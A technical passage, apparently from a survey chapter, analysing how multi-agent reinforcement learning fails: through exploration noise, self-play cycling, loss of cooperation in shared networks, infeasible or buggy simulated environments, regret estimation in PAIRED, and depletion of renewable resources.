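Random choices can hide the danger during training. If 40 agents each cross 90% of the time, they all cross together in only about 1.5% of attempts, and the average reward is about 0.91. Without the randomness, all 40 cross every time and the reward is zero. PPO's scores of 0.00 in large teams suggest that the tests removed most of this randomness. The engineer should therefore test the policy with as much randomness as it will have in use.

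Fu and colleagues argue that exploration, not credit assignment, causes the failure, because QMIX divides up credit and still fails in large teams. They say each learner treats its teammates' exploration as part of the environment, as though the bridge sometimes failed at random. Their derivation supports this explanation for PPO. The QMIX scores show that one method of dividing credit doesn't prevent the failure, but they don't rule out credit assignment as a contributing cause.

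### Cycling in self-play

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself or against an opponent that is also learning. This training can run indefinitely without producing a strong policy. The textbook section *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* uses the penalty kick in football as an example. In the only equilibrium, both players randomise, and an opponent can exploit any deterministic policy.

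In a simplified version, the kicker scores whenever the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. Let p be the probability that the kicker shoots left and q the probability that the goalkeeper dives left. If both players adjust their policies by gradient steps of size η, the updates are

p ← p + η(1 − 2q)

q ← q + η(2p − 1)

When the goalkeeper favours the left, the kicker moves to the right. The goalkeeper follows, the kicker returns to the left, and the cycle repeats. Each pair of updates moves the players slightly further from the equilibrium, p = q = 0.5. With η = 0.05, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step. Players who start 0.1 from the equilibrium circle it about five times in 320 steps. By then the distance has reached 0.5, and a player can end up choosing the same side every time.

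The kicker's reward against the current goalkeeper can't be used to identify policy collapse here, because the scoring rate averages about 50%, its equilibrium value, over each cycle. A flat average could equally mean that both players are improving at the same pace. The kicker's scoring rate against the best possible goalkeeper is more informative. A kicker who shoots left half the time scores 50% against any goalkeeper, while one who shoots left 90% of the time scores only 10% against a goalkeeper who always dives left. By this measure, a better policy is available and the learner has failed to keep it.

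An engineer can detect cycling by playing the latest checkpoint against many earlier ones. A cycling learner may beat its immediate predecessor but lose to a much older version. One remedy is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's whole record of past actions instead of its latest policy. Claus and Boutilier note that fictitious play converges in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In larger games, training against a pool of old checkpoints approximates fictitious play, but it requires storage for the pool and training time against outdated opponents.

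### Cooperation in a shared network

Agents that share parameters can also affect one another through their common policy, since each agent's experience changes it for all of them. Weng and Lee (2026) tested this in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid whose opposite edges join. At each step, every agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours and receives its average payoff.

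Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1 + d and the cooperator earns −d. The researchers varied d, the harshness of the payoffs, from 0.10 to 0.40. An agent observes only its own last action and those of its four neighbours. One DQN with a single hidden layer of 96 units chooses actions for all 900 agents and learns from their pooled experience.

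The agents explore through a softmax rule, which turns action values into probabilities. If defection has an estimated advantage of g, the probability of cooperating is

1 / (1 + e^(g/τ))

where τ is a temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly random. Weng and Lee lowered the temperature gradually over 95,000 training steps and measured exploration strength as its average over the first half of that period. They then switched learning off and recorded the share of cooperative actions for another 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.10. They averaged every result over 30 random seeds.

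Cooperation fell steadily as either exploration or harshness increased. With weak exploration, it stayed high even when the payoffs favoured defection more strongly. At a harshness of 0.25, stronger exploration shrank the average gap between the values of the two actions towards zero. The values themselves stayed bounded, so Weng and Lee rule out the value divergence that can ruin a single learner. The result also held on grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents, and changing the network size, replay buffer, discount factor, loss function or optimiser did not restore high cooperation under strong exploration.

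To explain the decline, Weng and Lee examined the network's hidden layer. With weak exploration, situations where agents cooperated and those where they defected occupied partly separate regions. With strong exploration, these regions became diffuse and the cooperative ones shrank. Weng and Lee conclude that a single network can't maintain useful features for agents in different local situations while all of them explore. They tested this explanation by changing the experiment in three ways.

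The first change limited network sharing by dividing the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. When all agents shared one network, the harshest payoff at which cooperation stayed above a chosen level fell continuously as exploration increased. With separate networks for the groups, it fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered.

Weng and Lee also gave the fully shared network extra information. The current temperature improved cooperation slightly at low and moderate exploration but reduced it below the baseline at high exploration. An indicator of training progress improved cooperation greatly, but only within a narrow range. With both signals, cooperation remained stable and even rose slightly as exploration increased.

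Finally, Weng and Lee changed which agents were neighbours. Cooperation followed nearly the same curve on the grid, on a modular network and on a random network in which every agent had four neighbours. On a small-world network, which combines local links with some long-distance ones, cooperation was low at every level of exploration. According to the abstract, random networks eliminate cooperation, but the results show this only for the small-world network. Weng and Lee attribute the difference to faster mixing across the population. That explanation is doubtful, because the random network also had long-distance links and behaved like the grid.

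### Whether the network or the payoffs caused the decline

Weng and Lee argue that incentives alone can't explain the decline, since cooperation fell as exploration increased while the payoffs stayed the same. But exploration also changes which behaviour earns more reward. Cooperation in a repeated game depends on neighbours responding to what an agent does. If neighbours often act at random, they punish defection and reward cooperation less reliably.

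*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) reports the same pattern without a neural network. Two players shared one Q-table and observed both players' previous actions. Always defecting is stable in this setting. Pavlov, which cooperates after the players have chosen the same action and defects after they have chosen differently, is also stable, but only if the players value future rewards enough and explore little. In batches of 100 runs, cooperation was common at low exploration and disappeared when each player took its less favoured action 20% of the time. At that rate, at least one player departs from its policy in 36% of rounds, compared with 2% when each departs 1% of the time. A table with eight entries has no hidden features to degrade, so a decline in cooperation under exploration is not by itself evidence of a fault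 in the network.

The low cooperation in Weng and Lee's experiment is also close to what a correct estimate of the one-round payoffs would produce. Suppose the harshness is d and a share x of an agent's neighbours cooperate. Defecting earns x(1 + d) and cooperating earns x − (1 − x)d, so defecting earns d more, whatever the value of x. At a harshness of 0.25, the true advantage of defection is therefore 0.25, provided the neighbours don't react to the agent's choice. An agent that has learned this advantage exactly cooperates in about 7.6% of steps at the test temperature of 0.10.

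With a discount factor of 0.99, constant mutual cooperation is worth 100. A value gap of 0.25 is tiny by comparison, but it is large enough to make agents defect more than nine times in ten. A gap of zero would produce 50% cooperation. The shrinking gap may therefore show that the network has lost a learned reason to cooperate, or that it has correctly learned that its neighbours no longer respond.

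The evidence from the hidden layer has a similar weakness. When most agents defect, the network has few examples of cooperation to represent, so the cooperative regions would shrink even if the payoffs had caused the change in behaviour. Limited capacity is also an unlikely explanation, because five binary observations give only 32 possible situations and the network needs two values for each. Larger networks raised cooperation when exploration was weak but made little difference when it was strong.

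The experiment with groups is weaker evidence than the recovery in its curve suggests. The groups cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee set their limit at 15% cooperation, compared with 55% for the shared network. They consider this acceptable because they compare trends, not levels. But agents can exceed 15% without a cooperative strategy. Even if they had learned the one-round advantage of defection exactly, the randomness that remains in the test would keep their cooperation above 15% at any harshness up to about 0.17.

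Sharing may even have helped the agents to cooperate. When all agents share one network, an agent's neighbours learn to cooperate in a given situation at the same moment it does. With ten random groups, only about one neighbour in ten belongs to the same group. Each group's network also learns from a tenth of the experience, so the comparison changes the amount of data as well as the sharing. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gave every agent on a lattice its own Q-table and used payoffs of the same form with a harshness of 0.1. Even at 1% exploration and the most favourable neighbourhood size, cooperation was only modest, and it became negligible when the discount factor was 0.7 or lower. These agents shared no network, so sharing could not have caused their low cooperation.

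There is also evidence that the payoffs alone don't explain the collapse. Defection is the better choice in a single round, but the agents play thousands of rounds. In Bertrand and colleagues' two-player game, Pavlov can be stable at low exploration when the discount factor γ exceeds the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. With Weng and Lee's payoffs, this ratio is d, which is at most 0.40, well below their discount factor of 0.99. The condition doesn't carry over exactly to a grid with four neighbours, but it shows that similar payoffs can support cooperation.

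The two added signals best support Weng and Lee's explanation. Adding them left the payoffs, the neighbours and the learning algorithm unchanged, yet cooperation no longer declined with exploration. What the network can observe therefore affects which behaviour the agents learn, though the reason is less clear. Weng and Lee suggest that the signals help the network distinguish situations that look alike at different stages of training. But the replay buffer holds 90,000 individual steps, which 900 agents produce in 100 time steps. The temperature hardly changes in that time, so the signals can do little to separate old experience from new within a single buffer. They may instead gradually shift the network's estimates during training.

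Weng and Lee also claim that cooperation stays poor when agents act greedily, always taking the action with the higher value. They report setting the test temperature to 1 for this check. Under the softmax rule, that makes choices more random than the usual 0.10 does, whereas a greedy test would need a temperature close to zero. Unless that description is wrong, the check doesn't establish the claim.

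### Whether low cooperation is a collapse

Weng and Lee compare the final behaviour of separate runs. Their results show how the final level of cooperation depends on the settings, but not whether cooperation fell during training. The word "collapse" suggests that the agents cooperated and then stopped, so it may not fit a run with strong exploration, which may never have reached high cooperation.

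If the designers want cooperation, the working definitions still class the poor runs as policy collapse, as they do for any social dilemma that ends in defection. The runs with weak exploration at the same payoffs show that the environment allowed cooperation. The agents also didn't earn a high reward for defecting, which rules out reward exploitation.

It is more questionable to call the result a failure of the learners, because each agent may be responding correctly to its own reward. The agents may have reached one of several equilibria, with early exploration determining which one. Mixtures of behaviours are also common in such games. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Q-learners on a lattice settled into a mixture of cooperation and defection, and that some cooperation persisted even when the temptation to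 defect was high. If further tests confirmed that no agent could gain by changing its policy alone, "convergence to a low-cooperation equilibrium" would describe Weng and Lee's result more precisely.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by replacing the shared network with a shared table of 64 values, one for each action in each of the 32 situations, and leaving everything else unchanged. If cooperation declined in the same way, the network's features could not be the main cause. A second experiment could make d slightly negative, so that cooperating has the higher payoff in every round. If the shared network still learned to defect under strong exploration, the payoffs could not be the cause. Weng and Lee did not test fully independent learners. Training 900 separate networks would show how much of the cooperation depends on sharing.

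## Failures caused by the environment

Agents can also fail because no policy they could have learned would have succeeded. To establish that a failure is environment-induced, an engineer must decide which joint policies count as available and then determine whether B, the best intended outcome those policies can reach, is below the success level.

### Attainable for whom

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-step task in which two agents each pick up one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they pick different ones. Suppose a learner is equally likely to meet a partner that always takes the first object or one that always takes the second, and can't tell which it has met. A central planner who knows the partner's habit succeeds every time, but no policy available to the learner succeeds more than half the time. If the designers require an 80% success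 rate, the learner's failure is environment-induced.

B also depends on which agents can change. If the designers train both agents, one can learn to always take the first object and the other to take the second, and B rises to 100%. A teammate therefore counts as part of the environment if its policy is fixed and as part of the joint policy if it is still learning.

An episode can also be too short for the task. A team that needs at least 120 steps to clear a warehouse fails in every 100-step episode, even if every agent sees the whole building.

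A planner with a full view has no advantage over the agents if the map never changes and every move has a predictable result, because each agent can memorise its part of the planner's solution and carry it out without observing anything. The planner gains an advantage when maps vary or results are random, because good choices then depend on information the agents may lack. An engineer should therefore state B together with what the agents observe, whether they can communicate, how many steps they have and which teammates are learning.

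### Faults in the task, the simulator and the training system

In an impossible task, the simulator works as intended but the agents cannot reach the goal, for example because the exit is behind a solid wall. A shortage of simulated food or fuel can also make the goal unreachable.

A simulator defect blocks a task that the designers meant to be possible. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop in which an agent must buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The pages looked plausible, but the route to the cart was missing. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without updating the database. No button could set the order status that the success test required, which alone made success impossible for any policy.

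Episode endings cause subtler problems when the learning algorithm doesn't distinguish between a task that is over and a time limit that has run out. Suppose a drone earns 1 point for every step it stays in the air, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Flying indefinitely is then worth 100 points. If the time limit interrupts a healthy flight, the correct value target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the code treats the interruption as a crash, the target is 1. A drone that can't observe the clock then receives contradictory targets for situations that look identical.

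This mistake leaves B unchanged, because a good policy would still keep the drone in the air. If the learner fails as a result, the failure counts as policy collapse under the working definitions, even though the fix is in the code rather than the learning settings. Other mistakes in how episodes end lower B. For example, if a simulator stops the episode for the whole team when the first agent reaches the exit, the second agent can never get out.

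Running out of computing resources can also make a run fail. Suppose a machine runs out of memory, several copies of the simulator crash, and the logging code records their unfinished episodes as zero reward. The reward curve drops although neither the policy nor the simulated world has changed. The problem would be visible in the crash logs and the number of completed episodes. Such a run is not a valid measurement, so it is not evidence for any of the three categories of failure.

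A failure caused by a computing shortage counts as environment-induced if the shortage changes what the agents can achieve. For example, if a robot controller has 50 milliseconds to choose each action but an overloaded machine takes 80, every action arrives late, and even an excellent policy may crash the robot.

### Proving that success is possible or impossible

A feasibility witness proves that success is possible. When results are random, the witness must reach the required level on average, because a single success could be luck.

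Failing to find a solution proves that an environment is impossible only if the search covered every possibility. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) illustrates this with a sequence of six environments. Agents trained on at least the last three succeeded in 100% of tests in the final environment, while an agent trained only on the last two succeeded in none. An engineer who had tried only the last two might have concluded that the final environment was impossible.

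Agents may fail to learn a solution even when one is proven to exist. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) study grid puzzles in which one agent can block a laser so that a teammate can pass safely. They translate the rules into logical formulas to certify that every solution within a set number of steps requires cooperation. Five multi-agent learning algorithms had near-zero joint success on unseen puzzles of this kind. More varied training helped individual agents, but not the whole team, reach the exit.

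Each certified puzzle has a solution, so the failures don't come from impossible layouts. But each certificate covers only one layout, so together they don't prove that a single joint policy, using only what the agents observe, could solve all the unseen layouts. Policy collapse is the more likely explanation, but a scripted team that solved new puzzles from the agents' own observations would be better evidence for it than the certificates are.

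To prove that success is impossible, an engineer needs an upper bound on B. A common method is to remove some of the agents' constraints and calculate the best result in the easier problem. If success is impossible there, it is also impossible in the real task.

Suppose two robots have 100 steps to deliver boxes, each robot carries one box at a time, and each round trip takes at least 10 steps. Even if the robots never get in each other's way, they can deliver at most 20 boxes. If a simple script delivers 12, the highest achievable number of deliveries, B, is between 12 and 20. A target of 10 is therefore possible, while 25 is impossible. Whether 15 is possible remains unknown until someone finds a script that delivers at least 15 boxes or proves that B is below 15.

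A generated environment can pass a simple feasibility check and still be unsolvable. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) generated 6,000 kitchens for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and used the A* path-finding algorithm to check that an agent could reach the pots, plates and other equipment. This check catches walled-off equipment, but it doesn't show that two cooks can pass each other in a corridor or finish enough dishes in time. A reachability check for one agent can also reject a workable kitchen, since cooks in separate halves can pass ingredients across a counter.

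### How PAIRED estimates regret

Regret is the best attainable return minus the return obtained. If the return measures the intended outcome, regret equals B − A. When the outcome is poor, low regret suggests that the environment is the cause, while high regret means that the agents could have done better. Regret is difficult to calculate, however, because it requires B.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a way of estimating it called PAIRED. Their aim was to generate useful training levels automatically. One network, the adversary, builds a maze. The agent that the researchers want to train, the protagonist, attempts it, and so does a second agent, the antagonist. The estimated regret is

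U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

where U is an agent's return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, while the protagonist learns to reduce it.

If the goal is unreachable, both agents score zero and the adversary gets no reward for the maze. An adversary rewarded only for minimising the protagonist's return benefits from making the goal unreachable, and in the experiments such adversaries built unsolvable mazes. The table shows how PAIRED would score four invented mazes in which the highest possible return is 1.

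| Maze | Best attainable return | Antagonist | Protagonist | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Moderately hard | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Very hard | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The estimate works well for the moderately hard maze. A high estimate shows that a better result than the protagonist's is possible, because the antagonist has achieved one. But the very hard maze gets the same score as the impossible one because neither agent has learned to solve it, so a low estimate does not show that the environment is at fault.

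PAIRED's main theorem states that the protagonist will minimise its worst-case regret if the players have reached a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and the maze together form the best possible response to the protagonist. An antagonist that fails a solvable maze may not meet that condition, so the theorem may not apply. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that multi-agent learning doesn't always converge.

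In practice, they let both agents attempt each maze several times and subtracted the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. They found this less noisy, but a lucky attempt can inflate the estimate. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the return is 1 or 0, whatever the agent does. With four attempts, the antagonist's best return averages 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, while the protagonist averages 0.5. The estimated regret is about 0.44, although the true regret is zero because no policy could do better.

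PAIRED produced useful training levels. Its agents solved 40% of trials in an unfamiliar labyrinth and 18% in a difficult maze. Agents trained against an adversary that minimised their return solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels solved no trials in either.

### Regret with several agents

When other agents are present, an estimate of regret must account for their behaviour. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which calculates regret for each combination of an environment and a set of co-players. Regret is measured against the best policy for that environment and those co-players, whose policies are treated as fixed.

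Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to cooperation. Their system trains a learner to work with unfamiliar teammates and generates new teammates that expose its weaknesses. Regret is the return a teammate achieves with its best partner minus the return it achieves with the learner.

Maximising this regret can produce teammates that sabotage the game. In a small test game, two agents choose H, T or S for up to five rounds. Matching on H or T earns 1, a mismatch earns 0, and S costs 1 and ends the game. Suppose the teammate always plays H and the learner always plays T. The learner earns 0, while the best partner would earn 5, so the regret is 5. If the teammate instead switches to S after the first mismatch, the learner earns −1. The best partner never mismatches, so it still earns 5 and the regret rises to 6.

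In the experiment, teammates trained to maximise plain regret were almost certain to choose S, the act of sabotage, in over a third of the 341 possible histories after which play continues. Wang and colleagues changed the objective so that teammates also had to remain able to succeed with some partner from the states that occur during play. The probability of sabotage then fell to nearly zero in every history.

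In a feasibility test, a script that succeeds from the start of the episode shows that the team could have succeeded, but not that it could still have recovered after the first mistake. To find out when success became impossible, an engineer must also test from the states that the agents reached.

Wang and colleagues don't know the exact best return with each test teammate. They train a partner to estimate it, then raise the estimate whenever another partner does better. Because each estimate is only the highest return a partner has achieved so far, the true regret may be higher.

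You and colleagues give priority to the kitchens and partners with the lowest returns, rather than using regret. With a simulated human partner, their agent outperformed MAESTRO and two other methods in all five unseen kitchens, using three random seeds. But an impossible kitchen would have the lowest return, so the method depends on screening out such kitchens beforehand. In the remaining kitchens, a low return could still result from either poor teamwork or a kitchen in which even the best team would cook little.

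Recent single-agent methods haven't solved the estimation problem. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments and that two common substitutes correlate poorly with learnability. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails, so it also gives the same score to impossible levels and levels the agent hasn't solved yet. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and so proposes a new one. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for errors in predicting how a level will respond to the agent's actions.

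These estimates can still be useful for choosing training levels. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), only 2.7% of random level-task pairs were solvable, and methods guided by estimated regret greatly outperformed random selection. When the researchers changed the sampling so that 83.4% of pairs were solvable, random selection caught up, reaching about 91.6% in tests, while the regret-guided methods improved by only one to three percentage points. Because the experiment changed the sampling directly, it is good evidence that unsolvable pairs had held back the randomly trained agents.

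### Repairing 500 simulated websites

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove impossible tasks before training. They used a language model to generate 500 websites, including shops, banks and government services, with 6,842 tasks in total. Each site had an average of 12.4 defects. Only 48.6% of the tasks had an executable trace, meaning a sequence of actions within a fixed limit that passed the task's success test.

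The system looks for defects with ordinary program checks and language-model reviewers, repairs the most damaging ones first, and then rechecks the affected parts. This raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%.

The repair process used the same kind of trace check as the main measurement, so the repaired sites might have passed the check without working. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a separately written checker, which rated 92.9% of sampled tasks feasible, and by replaying 240 tasks themselves, which gave 91.7%. The corresponding figures for the unrepaired sites were 46.1% and 44.8%, so most of the improvement appears to be real.

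However, the trace search, as described, stops when it finds a solution from any of a task's possible starting states. It therefore counts a task as feasible even if the task is impossible from another starting state.

The repairs also improved learning. With the full system, the agents succeeded in 58.7% of tasks on unseen sites. Without the component that checks feasibility, 75.6% of tasks were feasible and the agents' success rate fell to 38.5%. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues put individual defects back into repaired sites. Content errors, such as placeholder text, were the most common defects in the original sites, but missing buttons and inaccessible forms harmed learning more. The experiments used single agents trained with PPO, so the results don't show how a team would learn on these sites.

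### One label for each failed run

Zhang and colleagues also label each failed run with a single cause. They apply the following tests in order and stop at the first that fits:

1. The task has no executable trace: environment invalidity.
2. The simulator rejected a database update, or the final state breaks a consistency rule: state-update violation.
3. The run scored above 0.8 on a scale of progress from 0 to 1 but didn't complete the task: reward mismatch.
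4. The agent chose the wrong page element or filled in the wrong field: grounding error.
5. The agent missed a required subgoal: planning error.
6. None of the above: timeout or exploration failure.

The order makes sense for training, because a policy can't learn to complete an impossible task, but the order also hides any other cause of failure in those tasks. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks are impossible and the policy can complete only 40% of the feasible ones. It succeeds in 20 tasks and fails in 80. The rule attributes 50 failures to the environment and 30 to other causes, which here are all policy errors.

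If a policy attempts 100 tasks, its results might be labeled as 20 successes, 30 policy errors and 50 failures on tasks that the environment made impossible. Repairing the environment would raise the number of successes to 40, not the 70 that the labels might suggest, if the policy succeeds at the same rate on the repaired tasks as on the other 50. The policy would still fail 30 of the repaired tasks, and these errors become visible only after the repair. The number of policy errors would therefore double from 30 to 60, although the policy hasn't changed.

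Zhang and colleagues report that most failures in the repaired environments were due to the policy, and they consider this a sign of a cleaner training signal. That interpretation is reasonable, but the labels don't show how many of the same policy errors were already present in the original environments.

Applying the labels in this order can also attribute an agent's mistake to the simulator. The simulator rejects an update if the agent attempts it at the wrong time, for instance by submitting a form before it is valid. A single rejection is enough for the second label, even if the agent recovers and later fails for another reason. An agent that completes nine of ten equally weighted steps and forgets the last has a progress score of 0.9. The rule labels this a reward mismatch, although it may be a planning error.

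A related rule hides overlapping defects within the environment. When several kinds of defect block a task, Zhang and colleagues count only one, giving priority to missing workflow steps, then broken navigation, then inconsistent data and finally invalid content. They would therefore count the shop with the wireless mouse as missing a workflow step and leave the broken route to the cart out of the totals. Recording every test result for each run would preserve this information. An engineer would still also need to run the policy on a repaired version of the task to find errors that the policy never had a chance to make in the broken one.

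*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs of tasks that allow this comparison. Both tasks contain the same request, but one environment permits a solution and the other has been altered to prevent it. An independent solver completes the feasible version, and a reviewer looks for unintended ways around the alteration. The solver's success shows that the first task can be solved, but the evidence that the second can't is weaker, because the reviewer may have missed a workaround.

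The pairs test whether language-model agents complete feasible tasks and abstain from impossible ones. On 60 held-out pairs, changes to the software around the model raised correct abstention from 61.7% to 83.3%. Completion of the feasible tasks rose from 68.3% to 76.7%, so the agents had not simply learned to give up more often.

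## Resource starvation

Agents that need food, fuel or energy can run short because the environment never supplied enough, or because they used up a supply that would have lasted. Both are resource starvation, but under the working definitions only the first is an environment-induced failure. The resource need not be physical. A later section describes a swarm of agents that used up its pool of problems.

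### Supply and need in a regrowing stock

The usual model of a renewable resource is logistic growth. If N is the current stock and K is the most the environment can hold, the stock grows in each step by

rN(1 − N/K)

where r is the growth rate of a small stock. A nearly empty stock grows slowly because little is left to reproduce, and a nearly full one grows slowly because it has little room. Growth peaks at N = K/2, where it equals rK/4. No larger harvest can continue indefinitely.

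With r = 0.2 and K = 100, regrowth peaks at 5 units per step. If every agent needs one unit per step, six agents need more than the stock can regrow, so they must eventually starve under any joint policy. Four agents starting from a full stock can take one unit each forever, and the stock settles at about 72.

Six agents that start with a full stock can all eat for about 50 steps before it runs out, so the goal of keeping all six alive is feasible in a 40-step episode but impossible in a 100-step one.

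Four agents can still starve if they let the stock fall too far. Growth equals their harvest when 0.2N(1 − N/100) = 4, at N ≈ 27.6 and N ≈ 72.4. Between these levels, the stock grows by more than 4 per step and recovers. Below 27.6, growth no longer replaces what the agents harvest, so the stock shrinks, which slows growth further.

| Agents taking one unit each per step | Stock below which they exhaust the supply | Level at which a full stock settles |
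|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.4 | 81.6 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | any level | none |

Five agents together take exactly the peak growth, which leaves no safety margin, so any disturbance that pushes the stock below 50 starts a decline. A smaller harvest leaves some margin. In a simulated fishery in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a constant harvest of half the peak growth does not collapse the stock. A short-sighted agent in the same fishery tries to take 50% more than the peak.

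Suppose the four agents start with a full stock and take two units each per step. After 19 steps the stock is down to about 24. If they then return to one unit each, they will run out about 20 steps later. The environment was feasible under that demand at the start of the episode but no longer is. It may still be feasible under a lower demand. If all four agents can survive a single step without eating, the stock regrows to 27.9, just above the threshold, and can then feed them indefinitely. An engineer who wants to know whether a depleted run could have recovered must therefore also know how long the agents can go without eating. The stock cannot recover once it reaches zero, even if the agents stop eating.

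Adding food is a poor way to identify the cause. Doubling r to 0.4 raises the peak to 10, and a full stock can then support four agents that take two units each. The extra food would prevent the failure even though the agents' overharvesting caused it. A better test is to limit each agent's harvest, from the start of the episode, to what it needs. In the original environment, this limit saves four agents but not six.

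The training reward helps to classify the overharvesting. If it gives one point per unit harvested, agents that take two units each together earn about 190 points before the stock runs out, while four sparing agents earn a total of 400 in a 100-step episode. The greedy agents do worse on both the objective and the reward, so the failure counts as policy collapse, subject to the earlier reservation about social dilemmas.

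A low discount factor γ can make depletion optimal under the given reward. A unit left to grow becomes at most 1.2 units in the next step. With γ = 0.8, those 1.2 units are worth 0.96 now, so an agent rewarded per unit maximises its return by taking everything immediately, even if no other agent shares the stock. A higher γ might prevent this depletion, but a better optimiser would not.

### Experiments that set supply above and below need

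*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested the threshold rK/4 directly. Four copies of a language model acted as households sharing an energy reserve that regrew logistically to a maximum of 60 kilowatt-hours. After using their own daytime surplus, the households together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round. The researchers changed only r, which set the peak regrowth at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours. They ran three families of models ten times at each level, for 24 rounds per run.

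The reserve lasted when peak regrowth was at least equal to demand. Depletion was measured as how far the reserve fell below half its capacity, as a fraction of that level, averaged over the run. It was zero in almost every control run. Across the three families, average depletion ranged from 0.132 to 0.355 when peak regrowth was 10, and from 0.394 to 0.576 when it was 9.17. At the lowest regrowth, the reserve effectively ran out in 29 of 30 runs.

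This apparent shortage of supply also depended on demand, part of which the households could switch off. At the lowest regrowth, the shortfall was 1.83 kilowatt-hours per round. Ignoring the effect of wear on the reserve, the households could have closed it by cutting their nightly consumption of 40 kilowatt-hours by less than 5%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also computed a common policy that kept the reserve at or above half its capacity at every level of regrowth, so the depletion was avoidable. Whether the environment caused the failure depends on the designers' goal. It did if they wanted to meet all demand indefinitely, which was impossible, but not if they wanted to preserve the reserve, which small cuts could have achieved.

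Self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion either. In the researchers' calculations, households that each maximised their own service preserved the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95 and drained it at 0.90. The models' results resembled the 0.90 case, but poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth could produce the same pattern, so the researchers don't infer that the models discount the future this way. More reasoning effort reduced the gap from 0.455 to 0.102 for one model family and did not help the other two.

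In a second experiment, described in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) placed five language-model agents in a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven fish per round (35 for the group) and could starve if it got fewer. After each harvest the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity, so a full lake could lose half its fish each round and recover. Some groups could pass binding laws, such as catch limits. The table shows how often a group reached the last round without anyone starving, over 40 runs per cell.

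| Largest sustainable catch | Need | No one starved, without laws | No one starved, with laws | Average survivors without laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% | 3.12 |
| Falls to 32.5; average 35 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Falls to 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.45 |

In the first row, supply exceeded need by 15 fish per round, so the agents' own behavior caused the failures. Laws appeared to help there, though the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the last row, the lake could not feed five agents, and the environment seems to have caused the near-total failure.

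Most of the deaths in the last row were nevertheless avoidable. If four agents take the seven fish each needs and the fifth takes none, at least 28 fish remain, and they double to at least 56 by the next round. Four agents could have survived by following this simple script, but the groups averaged 0.45 survivors. The shortage explains the loss of one agent in five, and overfishing explains most of the rest.

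In a further variation that supports this reading, Rehm gave the groups that could pass laws a treasury of 100 units to distribute by law. The lake's shortfall was at most 7 units per round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so the treasury could have covered it. But only 10 of the 40 groups kept all five members alive.

The results of both experiments separate shortage from overuse, but they don't show how training leads agents to overuse a resource, because the language models did not learn from one run to the next.

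Common measures of success can blur the same distinction. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) ends a group's survival time when the stock falls to a threshold or when the first agent starves, whichever comes first. Survival time therefore doesn't distinguish a lake without fish from a full lake where one agent starves because others took its share. The paper also defines efficiency as the harvest divided by the largest sustainable harvest, averaged over time. In the logistic model above, agents that take 10 units per step empty a full stock after about 15 steps. Their average efficiency over a 30-step episode is still about 1, the ideal value, because the excess harvest early on offsets the lack of harvest later. Plotting the stock itself avoids both problems.

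### Learning to deplete a commons

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment on how learners exhaust a shared resource. Twelve agents in a grid world collect apples for one point each. An apple is more likely to regrow if other apples are nearby. Each episode lasts about 1,000 steps, and if the agents strip an area completely, nothing grows there until the next episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change any agent's score. Each agent learns with its own DQN from what it can see around it.

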